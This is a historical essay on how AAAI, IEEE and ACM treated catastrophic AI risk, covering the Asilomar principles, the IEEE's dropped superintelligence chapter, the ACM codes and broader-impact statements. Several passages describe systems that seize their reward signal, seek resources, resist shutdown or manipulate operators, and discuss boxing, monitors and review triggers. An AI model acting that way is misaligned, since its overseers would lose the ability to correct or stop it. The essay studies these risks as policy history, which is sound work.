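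Press coverage explains the timing of the January article. Researchers who had signed a bland letter about research were written about under headlines such as "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence", which Littman (2015) quoted with some exasperation. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, about the October article, lists fear itself as another risk. But a wish to calm the press does not explain why Dietterich and Horvitz recommended deeper study of superintelligence, since reassurance alone would have calmed it better.

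Better machine perception seems the best explanation for why Selman changed his mind, and press coverage the best explanation for the timing of the January article. Horvitz's views may have changed less. He had commissioned the 2008 panel, and Selman and Dietterich had both sat on it, so the shift among AAAI's leaders was partly the same few people asking more firmly for research they had already thought worthwhile.

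### AAAI's own steps and the Asilomar AI Principles

AAAI itself did little. Its January 2015 conference hosted the first International Workshop on AI and Ethics, according to The Conversation's *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (2015). The speakers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group devoted to the control of superintelligence. AAAI also created the ethics committee that Rossi co-chaired. The workshop and the committee gave the subject a place within the association but did not commit AAAI to a view.

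In July 2015, six former AAAI presidents and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed another Future of Life Institute letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The former presidents signed as individuals, but this was a bolder position than the January letter or the October article took on superintelligence, since neither called for a prohibition.

Dietterich gave his presidential address at AAAI's conference in Phoenix in February 2016, and *AI Magazine* published it as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). It is about how machines can cope with what they do not know. He distinguished "known unknowns", which a system can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its model of the world leaves out. A driverless car can estimate the probability that a pedestrian will step into the road. If its designers never thought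 of a sofa falling off a lorry, the car cannot estimate the probability of that happening, and the best it can do is notice that something is wrong and act cautiously. Dietterich described eight lines of research on such problems and asked for more. His own grant was for methods of spotting such anomalies. The address brought safety to AAAI's most prominent platform, but it was about robustness in high-stakes uses of AI rather than whether machines might one day escape control.

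The first report of the One Hundred Year Study followed that September. Its panel concentrated on life in a typical North American city in 2030. According to the summary reposted as *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to in the near future. In 2016 this was a reasonable answer about 2030, but it left open the questions in Horvitz's memo. He had asked, with no time limit, how a loss of control might come about and what research could prevent it. The panel's recommendations were mostly about government expertise and research into fairness, security and privacy.

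AI researchers returned to Asilomar in January 2017 for a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. According to CSER (2017), the Future of Life Institute organised it, as it had the 2015 meeting. The participants drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported, and more than a thousand AI researchers later signed them. AAAI did not issue the principles, but they went further than anything its leaders had published. One principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, which is hard to reconcile with confidence in the complexity objection. Another is to plan against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact.

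The principles also require "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves, but they do not specify what those measures should be. By contrast, the biologists' 1975 statement set out precautions for each kind of experiment.

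## The IEEE's chapter on superintelligence, 2016 to 2026

In December 2016, a committee working under the IEEE's name published a seven-page chapter on AGI and superintelligence in the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The chapter was more specific about safety measures than the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up a month later. The finished book, which the IEEE published in 2019, did not include the chapter.

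### From IEEE Spectrum to the Global Initiative

The IEEE's members had already met these ideas in June 2008, the year Horvitz commissioned AAAI's panel, when their magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity. Vinge described signs that might show one was coming. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligent machines could speed up growth as farming and industry once had, until the world economy doubled in weeks rather than years. The science journalist John Horgan thought neuroscientists understood the brain far too poorly for anyone to copy it soon. Other contributors discussed whether a machine could be conscious. The contributors mostly argued about whether such machines would arrive and what they would be like, and much less about how to control them.

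The IEEE's next step was much larger: in April 2016 it launched the Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems. The initiative's executive director, Havens (2017), writes in *Ethically Aligned Standards* that its mandate was to produce a practical guide to pressing ethical questions for people who build the technology. The First Edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* credits Eileen Lach, formerly the IEEE's general counsel, as a strong catalyst for the project, so the push came at least partly from a staff lawyer.

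More than 100 people wrote the first draft, which was published eight months after work began. The IEEE calls the process "bottom up, globally open and transparent". The contributors came from law, philosophy, policy and business as well as AI, and worked in eight committees. A co-chair of the committee on general principles recalls in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* that they kept to a very demanding timetable and met mostly by phone, with one gathering in The Hague in August.

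Unlike AAAI's 2008 panel, the IEEE's process included people from the institutes most worried about catastrophe. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, chaired the committee on AGI and superintelligence. People who took claims of catastrophic risk seriously therefore wrote the text.

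When a process is open to volunteers, each subject tends to go to the people who care most about it. The chapter is therefore good evidence of what safety researchers wanted from the profession in 2016, but not of what the IEEE's 400,000 or so members thought. The chapter was not an official IEEE position either. The title page described the draft as "For Public Discussion", and the committees called their proposals "candidate recommendations".

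### Why the committee expected trouble

The committee began by saying that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution and bring unprecedented prosperity. But it thought a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed" without a concerted effort by AI researchers. It gave no dates or probabilities and did not mention human extinction.

Its main concern was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. By a capable system it meant one that can pursue complicated goals, with little supervision, in many different areas. The committee took three possible failures from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues:

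- A system that learns from a reward signal might take control of the signal instead of doing the work, like a pupil who fills in his own school report.
- A system might behave well in the situations it learned from and badly in new ones.
- A system that learns by trial and error might try something that nobody can undo.

None of these requires a superintelligence. The committee then turned to much more capable systems, citing Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Like Russell and colleagues, it expected such systems to seek resources and preserve themselves unless their designers explicitly gave them a reason not to. It did not answer Dietterich and Horvitz's objection based on complexity theory.

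The chapter mostly cites people who were already working on AI safety, such as Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, but some of the cited work had ties to AAAI. The committee took its definition of corrigibility from a paper by Soares and colleagues that AAAI published from its workshops in January 2015. For methods of spotting unfamiliar inputs, it cited a paper that Dietterich co-wrote.

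The second problem was that safety may be hard to add later. The committee compared AI systems to brains, which natural selection produced by keeping small changes that worked. Brains are intelligent, but nobody designed them to be understood, and rebuilding one so that it could be trusted with unchecked power would be very difficult. Researchers also develop AI systems partly through repeated small improvements, so these systems may present the same difficulty.

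The committee's other comparison was with the programming language C. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero, whereas some other languages store the text's length at the start. To copy a name, a C program copies each letter until it reaches the zero. Suppose the name has 20 letters and the programmer has set aside room for 8. The copy takes up 21 places, counting the zero, and overwrites the next 13, which may hold important data. Attackers still use this kind of overflow to break into computers.

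C's designers marked the end of a string with a zero because this saved memory and made for elegant code. Storing the string's length instead would have made it easier to check whether the text fits in the space set aside for it, although a careless programmer could still have skipped the check. The example illustrates the committee's point well because a small early decision became very hard to reverse once so much software depended on it. It is less helpful for judging whether AI researchers could have recognised the equivalent decision in 2016.

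### What it asked researchers to do

The committee wanted AI researchers to adopt a "safety mindset", based on what the security expert Bruce Schneier had called the security mindset. Engineers usually ask how to make a system work, while people with this mindset also ask how it could be made to fail. The committee suggested studying inputs deliberately chosen to make a system fail.

The IEEE committee set five goals for research teams: work on known safety problems, make their systems' reasoning understandable to operators, build secure places to develop and test potentially dangerous systems, make systems fail gracefully in unfamiliar conditions, and make them corrigible. Corrigible systems would not resist being shut down, and the committee preferred systems that would also help their operators shut them down if that was difficult.

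Two of these goals mention "rapid capability gain". The committee wanted a team to understand its system well enough to know it would stay safe even if its abilities suddenly grew. This was a sensible way to handle Good's intelligence explosion, because engineers can prepare for an event without agreeing on how likely it is. AAAI's 2008 panel, by contrast, had let its scepticism about the explosion shape its advice to the public.

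A secure testing environment, or "box", restricts what a system can reach while people study it. The committee wanted teams to share such tools, but considered them, like monitors and tripwires, useful only as a second line of defence. It recommended systems that are "safe by design", meaning that the box and other precautions prove unnecessary if everything goes to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators does not qualify, even if it cannot do so.

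The biologists of 1975 had also used two kinds of protection: sealed laboratories, which roughly correspond to confining an AI system in a box, and weakened bacteria, which roughly correspond to building a system with no reason to cause harm. But biologists could grow a weakened strain and count the surviving cells, and the NIH could set a limit of one survivor in 100 million. The IEEE committee had no comparable way to measure a system's reasons for acting, so a team could not have shown that it met the recommendation.

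The committee also recommended review boards for projects that aim at very capable and autonomous systems. It expected researchers to be too optimistic about the dangers of their own work, and noted that boards already reviewed research in medicine and the social sciences. Each board would consist of impartial experts from several fields and would follow a project from the start. Three kinds of event might trigger a special review:

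1. The system performs dramatically better than anyone expected.
2. It improves itself rapidly.
3. It resists correction or shutdown.

Choosing the triggers in advance is probably the best idea in the chapter. A team that has just had a spectacular result is badly placed to judge whether the result is alarming, and a rule made earlier removes that decision from the team. But the committee did not define "dramatically" or "rapidly", and it did not give the boards the power to stop a project. It expected institutions to set up their own boards, and cited Google DeepMind and the company Lucid AI as examples. It also listed protection from lawsuits and bad publicity among a board's benefits. That protection might appeal to a company's managers, but it could also make the board reluctant to find anything wrong.

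The committee suggested turning to the Partnership on AI, an industry group that technology companies had formed a few months earlier, for common rules. This was an odd choice, since the IEEE is one of the world's main standards organisations and could have started its own standard for review boards.

The committee's last recommendations were about openness. It wanted researchers to share safety work across companies and countries, and to be able to warn the wider community about an unsafe laboratory "without fear of retribution". It was less sure about publishing other results, because a team's account of how it came close to building a very capable system might help somebody less careful. It thought researchers should weigh that risk against the benefits of openness. The IEEE publishes a large share of the world's engineering research, but the committee did not ask it to change its own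 submission rules.

Another committee called for an independent international body to check whether products meet ethical criteria, and cited a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. The law committee recommended requiring human oversight only where an AI system's main purpose is to improve human performance or eliminate human error, and considered it self-defeating for driverless cars. The law and superintelligence committees had very different instincts about how closely people should supervise machines, but their positions do not quite contradict each other, because a car can be easy to shut down even if nobody watches it drive.

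### The 2017 version and its critics

The first draft attracted more than 200 pages of comments, according to the IEEE. The second version, released in December 2017, was almost twice as long. The IEEE reported in its summary that several hundred people from six continents were taking part by then. They added chapters on well-being, policy, classical ethics, machines that respond to emotion, and mixed reality, which blends real and virtual surroundings.

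The chapter on superintelligence survived with its main ideas, including the safety mindset and a recommendation that good results should not depend on the virtue of whoever operates the system. But it now made up a smaller share of the book, because most of the growth was in other subjects.

The IEEE posted the responses in full, and several in its *EADv2 Feedback* concern the chapter. Marek Havrda and Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI, a company trying to build AGI, thought the chapter had missed the danger of a race. They warned that companies and governments competing to be first with a powerful system might neglect safety or ignore agreements, and that a few people might keep the benefits. They proposed that the teams developing AGI discuss incentives for cooperating and overseeing one another, to reduce risks "including existential risks to humanity".

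The committee wrote mostly as though each team could decide for itself how careful to be, which left a gap in its advice. Its review boards might restrain an overconfident researcher, but they would do little to help a cautious company whose rivals had no boards.

Cathy Cobey, a partner at the accounting firm EY, doubted that designers could make good results independent of the operator's virtue, because operators sometimes receive the code and can change it. She suggested contracts that restrict how customers use a system, keeping ownership of the code, and monitoring operators. These are practical ways to control bad operators, but the committee wanted a system that would turn out well even in a bad operator's hands, which may well be impossible.

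Babita Ramlal, of the innovation office in Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General, wanted independent outsiders to review some systems, such as those that threaten jobs in many industries or could help organised crime. She also recommended updating workplace safety laws. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, criticised self-regulation in general and listed banks, carmakers and tobacco companies among its failures. Ramlal's call for outside review and Nippoldt's criticism both apply to the review boards, since the institutions that set them up would be reviewing their own projects.

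Lachlann Tierney, an Australian policy researcher writing in a personal capacity, complained that the word "alignment" appeared only six times in the document. He suggested that the IEEE use more of Christiano's work. But Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, asked for an end to pictures of "men and robots taking over". She argued that experience with sustainability campaigns had shown that fear does not work.

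The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, took a more moderate position. It asked the IEEE to include simple systems already in use, because they were having dramatic effects and people tend to trust a machine's answer too readily. It also argued that today's systems will be the foundation for tomorrow's, so good habits adopted now would carry over. This is a reasonable case for starting with near-term risks, and it fits the committee's argument from C. The case is weaker for problems that do not yet exist in simple systems, because a team can become very good at removing bias from a hiring program without learning anything about a system that has reasons to avoid being switched off.

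### The missing chapter

The IEEE published the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. According to the acknowledgements, it left out the chapters on AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (formerly called mixed reality) "for timing reasons". The acknowledgements thank the chairs by name, including Bourgon and Mallah, and describe the committees' work as continuing. The chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they had passed review and the IEEE had accepted them.

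The stated reason is plausible. Volunteers wrote the chapters, and a committee could easily have fallen behind as the project grew. Cammozzo (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition (EAD1e)*, reposted an IEEE announcement that the second draft had drawn more than 300 pages of comments and that over 1,000 people had since helped to write, edit and review the text.

"Timing" does not explain why these three committees were late. Two of them, on superintelligence and weapons, had chapters in both drafts and still did not finish. The chapters on policy, classical ethics, emotion and well-being were newer, yet the First Edition includes them.

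One possible explanation is controversy. Autonomous weapons and superintelligence were probably the subjects on which the IEEE's members and corporate supporters were most likely to disagree, and the phrase about chapters being "accepted by IEEE" shows that somebody could have rejected them. But controversy does not explain the case of extended reality very well, because few people would have objected to a chapter about virtual worlds. There is also no public sign that anyone at the IEEE tried to block the chapter on superintelligence, and anyone who wanted to suppress it would probably not have thanked its chairs and announced that it might still appear.

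Another possibility is that the book had become more practical. The First Edition opens with a chapter titled "From Principles to Practice" and is meant for engineers, companies and governments to use. Superintelligence and extended reality were both largely about the future, so their committees may have found it harder to offer advice that people could apply immediately. This explanation fits the weapons chapter less well, since armies already had partly autonomous weapons. Each of these explanations accounts for two of the three chapters, while ordinary delay could account for all three. Controversy may also have played a part in a delay, because people take longer to agree on a difficult text.

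Whatever the cause, the First Edition gave readers a different picture of the risks. Its introduction mentions warnings about privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic harm, the security of critical infrastructure and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being", and the last of these is the closest it comes to the catastrophic claim. The book does address human control by asking governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines. But such a rule works only if people can decide what a machine does, and the missing chapter was about machines that people might no longer be able to control.

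### From ethics to standards

The Global Initiative's second purpose was to suggest technical standards. A law or a customer can more easily require a company to meet a standard than to have a safety mindset. By December 2016 the IEEE had approved three projects that the initiative had inspired. P7000 covered a process for addressing ethical concerns during design, P7001 covered the transparency of autonomous systems, and P7002 covered data privacy. All three had become standards by the end of 2022. The IEEE drops the "P", which stands for "project", when it approves the finished standard.

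None of the three is about loss of control. A company following the first could consider it if the people it consulted raised the matter. The second is more relevant, because operators who can see why a machine acted as it did are more likely to notice that something is wrong. But a good explanation after the event does not solve the problem Wiener had warned about, that people may work out the reasons too late to intervene.

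The P7009 project dealt with fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems and became a standard in 2024. This sounds like the superintelligence committee's subject, but engineers usually use "fail-safe" more narrowly, for a machine that goes into a harmless state when it breaks down, as a lift's brakes grip when its cable snaps. In feedback the IEEE published on the 2017 version, the engineer Emil Vlad pointed out that stopping is not always harmless. An aircraft's flight computer must keep working in some reduced form, because switching off in mid-air would cause an accident.

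Fail-safe design would help with many of the losses of control that Dietterich and Horvitz discussed, in which a bug or an unfamiliar situation makes a system misbehave. It would help less with the danger in the missing chapter, that a machine may resist being switched off because it is pursuing its goal efficiently. Such a machine has not broken down, so nothing would trigger its fail-safe. Engineers would first have to treat resistance to shutdown as a kind of failure and agree on how to test for it. The 2016 committee had done the first of these when it made such resistance a trigger for special review.

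P3396 is a broader project to write a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. An IEEE recommended practice is weaker than a full standard because it sets out what users should do rather than what they must do to comply. A working group could include loss of control under "risk" or "safety", but the project's title does not mention it, and a company could evaluate many other kinds of risk without considering it.

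The IEEE has also renewed the Global Initiative, this time with a "Safety First Principle". But putting safety first is useful only when people know which dangers they are guarding against, and the principle applies as much to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as to a system that nobody can switch off.

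## The ACM's code of ethics and policy statements

On 8 October 1984, 32 years before the IEEE's committee wrote about superintelligence, the ACM Council resolved that computers can and do fail, and that failure matters most where it would put the public at extreme risk. Its examples included air traffic control, medical systems and weapons. The Council wanted to know how reliable such systems needed to be, and whether the people checking them were independent of those with something to gain.

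### The RISKS Forum and nuclear war

The resolution opened the first issue of the RISKS Forum, an online digest that the computer scientist Peter Neumann started for the ACM on 1 August 1985. Readers sent in reports of computer failures and argued about the causes. In his *Annual Report of the ACM Committee on Computers and Public Policy (CCPP)* (2018), Neumann estimated that the forum involved "many tens or even hundreds of thousands" of people. He was still running it unpaid, and he was frustrated that most of his 1995 book on computer risks remained true.

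The forum's early readers were preoccupied with nuclear war. In 1983 President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a system for shooting down Soviet missiles in flight. Neumann's (1986) index to the first 45 issues, in *RISKS-1.46*, lists SDI or Star Wars in 25 of them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an advisory panel on the project, argued that nobody could trust its software because it couldn't be tested under realistic conditions before a war, and there would be no time to fix it once the missiles were in the air.

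This was a catastrophic risk claim about computing, and ACM members debated it in an ACM forum thirty years before the Puerto Rico meeting. Parnas's reasoning resembles a common worry about superintelligence, that a system might have to work properly the first time because nobody would be around to correct it afterwards. But Parnas feared errors in the program, not its intelligence. The forum usually discussed AI in more modest forms. The second issue of the RISKS Forum, *RISKS-1.2* (1985), had an item on AI programs that help doctors make diagnoses.

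McCarthy (1985) objected to the forum's premise in *The risks of not using computers*, complaining that the risks of doing without a technology are just as real but take imagination to think of. One of his examples was a delay in linking police databases while a wanted murderer was at large. In 2014, Horvitz similarly expected the harm from delaying useful AI to outweigh the concerns about it. The argument is fair for police databases and medical software but weaker against Parnas, because a country that goes without an unreliable missile shield is no worse off than before.

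### The codes of 1992 and 2018

The ACM Council adopted a code of ethics in 1992 and replaced it in 2018, after a task force led by Don Gotterbarn consulted members. Both codes are official positions, and they differ most over harm and risk.

| Subject | 1992 code | 2018 code |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of harm | Injury or negative consequences, such as loss of information or property | Negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, with mental injury and damage to reputation among the examples |
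| Intended harm | No separate rule | Those responsible must make sure it is ethically justified and keep it to a minimum |
| Unintended harm | Follow accepted standards of design and testing, and often assess social consequences | Follow best practice, and analyse the effects of combining data and the emergent properties of systems |
| Reporting danger | Report signs of danger that might cause serious personal or social damage | Report signs of risk that might result in harm |
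| Before reporting | Make an assessment of the risk that is "credible" | Assess the situation carefully |
| Machine learning | No mention | Take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks |
| Systems that society depends on | No separate rule | Take special care of them |

The older code was mainly about whether a program did what its makers had promised. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* explains that the new one also asks developers to look for harmful side effects and possible misuse. Its example is research on building 3D models of people from photographs, work that others could use for surveillance.

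*ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*, a summary on Linux.com, quotes the sentence on machine learning. The next sentence of the code (ACM, 2018) is more demanding. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently while people are using it, "or it should not be deployed". Uncertainty alone can therefore be a reason not to release a system. Neither the Asilomar AI Principles nor Dietterich and Horvitz's article included a rule of this kind.

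The rule suits problems that can be corrected much better than those that can't. A company can check every month whether its hiring program has started to reject older applicants, and fix it if so. Frequent checks help less with irreversible failures, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. The rule also applies only when a system is deployed, so it doesn't cover a developer who loses control of an AI system during training or testing. The biologists' statement of 1975 applied to the experiment itself, and so covered an accident in a laboratory that had no intention of releasing anything.

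Neither the ACM's 1992 code nor its 2018 code mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, but neither definition of harm excludes them. Under both codes, a member with good reason to think a project might end in catastrophe would have a duty to report it, and perhaps to "blow the whistle" if managers did nothing. It is difficult to decide what counts as a good reason. The 1992 code warned against "capricious or misguided" reports and told members to seek advice from other computing professionals. In 1992, most of them would presumably have advised against reporting a risk of runaway superintelligence. The 2018 code kept the warning but dropped the word "credible", which makes it slightly easier to report a danger that others find far-fetched.

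Enforcement is weak. A member who breaks the code can lose membership, and the 2018 code asks members to consider reporting violations they notice. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Gotterbarn said the ACM had disciplined or expelled some people under the 1992 code but that "it didn't happen a lot". The ACM planned case studies and an advice column called "Ask an Ethicist" to help members apply the new code. The code also binds people, not companies, so if an engineer refuses to release an unpredictable system, a colleague may release it instead.

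### The argument in the ACM's magazine

After Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 article, *Communications of the ACM* published several others on whether AI threatened humanity. Alan Bundy, a veteran AI researcher at Edinburgh, argued in the February 2017 issue that it did not.

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) argued that there are many kinds of intelligence. He thought that people who expect a singularity instead imagine a single scale, rather like IQ, on which machines are gradually climbing past animals and people. AI systems, in his view, are very good at one kind of intelligence and useless at the rest. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could not pick up a pawn. He argued that faster chips would not change this, because progress also needs new ideas. Bundy did not consider AGI impossible, but he had lived through too many cycles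 of hype to expect it soon.

Bundy thought the real danger came from machines that are too dumb, because people watch a program win at Go, assume it is clever in other ways, and trust it with jobs it cannot do. A medical program, for example, may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was not designed to handle. He wanted AI systems to detect when a request falls outside their expertise and warn the user. He thought such mistakes would harm individuals but not humanity as a whole.

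Bundy then made a large exception for dumb machines, which could threaten humanity if people let them fire weapons of mass destruction. SDI had come close to that. It would have had to respond within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had overruled them. Bundy was one of the computer scientists who campaigned against SDI. His article therefore rejects one catastrophic risk claim but accepts another that Wiener would have recognised, in which a machine acts faster than its operators can understand what it is doing.

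In the same issue, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) raised a different objection, arguing that the case for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". Many disasters are logically possible, so people should first ask how likely each one is and whether anyone understands it well enough to act. They thought that climate change and gene editing passed this test but superintelligence failed it, because the advances in deep learning had come in narrow tasks, mostly with hand-labelled examples, and none of the programs was improving itself. They considered job losses from automation a much more substantive threat.

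Dubhashi and Lappin's test is sensible, but the biologists of 1974 would have failed it. Berg and his colleagues had no estimate of the size of the risk, and asked for a pause partly to find out. Dubhashi and Lappin had a better case for asking for understanding, since the biologists at least knew which experiments worried them.

The magazine also printed a letter from Myriam Abramson disputing Bundy's view of recent progress, along with his reply. Abramson argued that Bundy's four examples left out too much. She wrote that deep learning had brought machine vision and speech recognition close to human performance, that new methods would need fewer labelled examples, and that general intelligence might soon spread through networks and household devices. She thought that smart machines threatened humanity "in indirect ways", but did not describe any. Bundy replied that she was extrapolating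 from success in a narrow area, which was exactly the mistake he had warned about.

Abramson has turned out to be closer to right about breadth. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss a patient's symptoms, and it learned much of this from unlabelled text. That weakens Bundy's reason for thinking AGI is distant, and Dubhashi and Lappin's too. But Bundy's warning about misplaced trust is probably more useful now that a model can sound expert on almost anything.

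*How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018), a longer article published that March, explained how a capable machine might damage a society. It began with concerns about intelligent robots that lack morality or ethics. Engineers often design a machine to maximise *utility*, a number that measures how well it is achieving its goals. Kuipers argued that this tends to make the machine exploit people's vulnerabilities, which destroys the trust that cooperation needs.

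The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows why. Two players can each cooperate or exploit the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one exploits, the exploiter gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both exploit, each gets 1. Exploiting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two perfect maximisers end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. People often avoid this result because they have social norms, including morality, that reward trustworthy behaviour. Kuipers concluded that robots should follow such norms and show people that they do.

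He applied this to the self-driving car that must either hit a child or kill its passenger. A careful driver would have noticed the narrow street and slowed down before facing that choice. This is also good advice for larger dangers, because precautions are usually easier to take before a crisis than during one.

Kuipers took the danger of a badly chosen goal more seriously than Bundy did, but he was writing about robots that live among people and need their trust. Norms restrain selfish people partly because others can punish them or refuse to cooperate with them again. A superintelligence that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would lose that reason to behave well. It would have to value the norms for their own sake, and nobody knew how to ensure that it would.

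Parnas had already returned to the subject in October 2017. *The real risks of artificial intelligence* (Parnas, 2017) drew lessons for the present from the early days of AI research. It ran in "Inside Risks", a column that Neumann's committee had overseen since 1990. None of these articles was an official ACM position. The articles largely agreed that people put too much faith in machines, but disagreed about whether machines would ever become capable enough to cause a different kind of trouble.

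### The conference with AAAI

In February 2018 AAAI and the ACM held the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, in New Orleans. Researchers could now publish peer-reviewed work on AI's dangers at a conference that two of the three societies sponsored. The four programme chairs were Rossi, the economist Jason Furman, the law professor Gary Marchant and the philosopher Huw Price, who had co-founded CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks. AAAI's 2008 panel had recommended this kind of mix of disciplines.

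At the first conference, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* warned that even talking about an AI race between countries could be dangerous, because a competitor who believes in the race has a reason to neglect safety. GoodAI had just made much the same complaint about the IEEE's chapter.

Two years later, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticised the usual division between near-term and long-term work. They found that people use the two terms for at least four things: how capable the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. These do not always go together. For example, a nuclear false alarm is extreme but needs no advanced AI, and the gradual loss of jobs may take decades without causing any deaths. These differences matter for judging the ACM, which has often dealt with extreme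 harms from simple systems.

### The proposal to change peer review

In March 2018 members of the Future of Computing Academy, which the ACM had set up for early-career researchers, tried to use the societies' strongest power, their control over publication. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University was lead author on their proposal, *It's Time to Do Something*.

"It's Time to Do Something," a 2018 proposal from the ACM Future of Computing Academy, argued that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work more readily than they mentioned its harms. It wanted peer reviewers to insist that every paper discuss both its likely positive and negative effects. Authors who expected the harm to outweigh the benefits would have to discuss what new technology or policy might reduce it. Reviewers would judge whether authors had disclosed the effects honestly, not whether the effects were good,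 so a paper on a dangerous technique could still be published if it described the danger.

The proposal was not an official position, and the ACM did not make it a general rule for its conferences. But it needed no new institution, since reviewers already read every paper. It also went further than the IEEE's committee, which had asked researchers to weigh the risks of openness but had left submission rules unchanged.

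NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried something similar in 2020. A separate foundation runs it, not one of the three societies. The organisers required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Very theoretical papers could state that this did not apply to them. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which includes whether the paper discusses possible negative effects.

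Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos then studied a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), which they presented at the AAAI/ACM conference. They sorted the statements by theme and found that authors varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. The main concerns included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, all near-term risks.

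*AI Ethics Statements* (2022), by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, collected the statements from every paper and compared how willing authors in different countries, subjects and kinds of institution were to discuss harm as well as benefit. It concluded that a rule requiring such statements needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what authors write. Incentives are probably the hardest part, because an author gains little by describing how a paper might hurt people and may irritate a reviewer.

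These studies examined what authors wrote, which doesn't show whether anyone changed a project because of it. A requirement at submission is badly timed to prompt such changes because the research is already finished, whereas the biologists' letter of 1974 had asked people to think before starting.

Paper-by-paper disclosure can also miss catastrophic risks that build up across many papers. NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020. If dangerous AI eventually results from thousands of small improvements, each author can truthfully write that one paper makes almost no difference, and nobody is responsible for describing their combined effect. Recombinant DNA risks were easier to assess individually because a single experiment could in principle have caused the harm.

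### The Technology Policy Council

The ACM addresses governments through its Technology Policy Council, which coordinates policy committees in the United States and Europe. The council issues statements in its own name, so they are not strictly official ACM positions.

On 1 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the ACM (2022) announced the policy council's nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems. One is about minimising harm, and others cover security, transparency and the competence of the people in charge. The principles were meant mainly for systems that help governments and companies make decisions about people.

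The ACM's policy committees responded quickly to ChatGPT. *GenAI* (2023), a blog post by the ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), dates the committees' principles for generative AI to 27 June 2023. Four weeks earlier, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement calling for a global effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The committees did not repeat the word "extinction", but in their introduction they refer to generative AI's potential for "significant or even catastrophic harm" and warn that existing ways of avoiding such harm will probably not be enough. This appears to be the closest that any ACM policy body has come to endorsing the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

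The introduction does not specify the kind of catastrophe, and most of the eight principles concern familiar problems such as ownership, personal data and energy use. Under the principle called "correctability", companies should keep public lists where people can report a system's errors. Despite the similar name, this differs from the corrigibility that the IEEE's committee had wanted, because a chatbot could meet the principle and still resist being switched off.

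The principle on limiting deployment is stronger. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, providers should assess risks and consider ranking them from unacceptable to minimal. The committees added that no high-risk system should operate without safeguards, including human oversight and a clear consensus that its benefits will substantially outweigh its harms. Taken literally, this would stop many products, since a clear consensus about AI is rare. Jeanna Matthews, who helped write the principles, had more everyday cases in mind. She told BigDATAwire (*Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says*, 2023) that using ChatGPT to write a poem, or to polish text on a subject the user knows well, is very different from using it where nobody can catch its mistakes.

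The council also publishes TechBriefs, short bulletins for policymakers. On its ACM web page, the council described their main purpose as "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". In its brief on generative AI, however, the council called for regulation at every stage from design to deployment and for legal liability when companies behave irresponsibly, according to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023). It also wanted controls to be proportionate to the scope and scale of each product's risks. The biologists had also matched containment to risk, with a table showing researchers which laboratory to use, but the brief left that kind of detail to governments.

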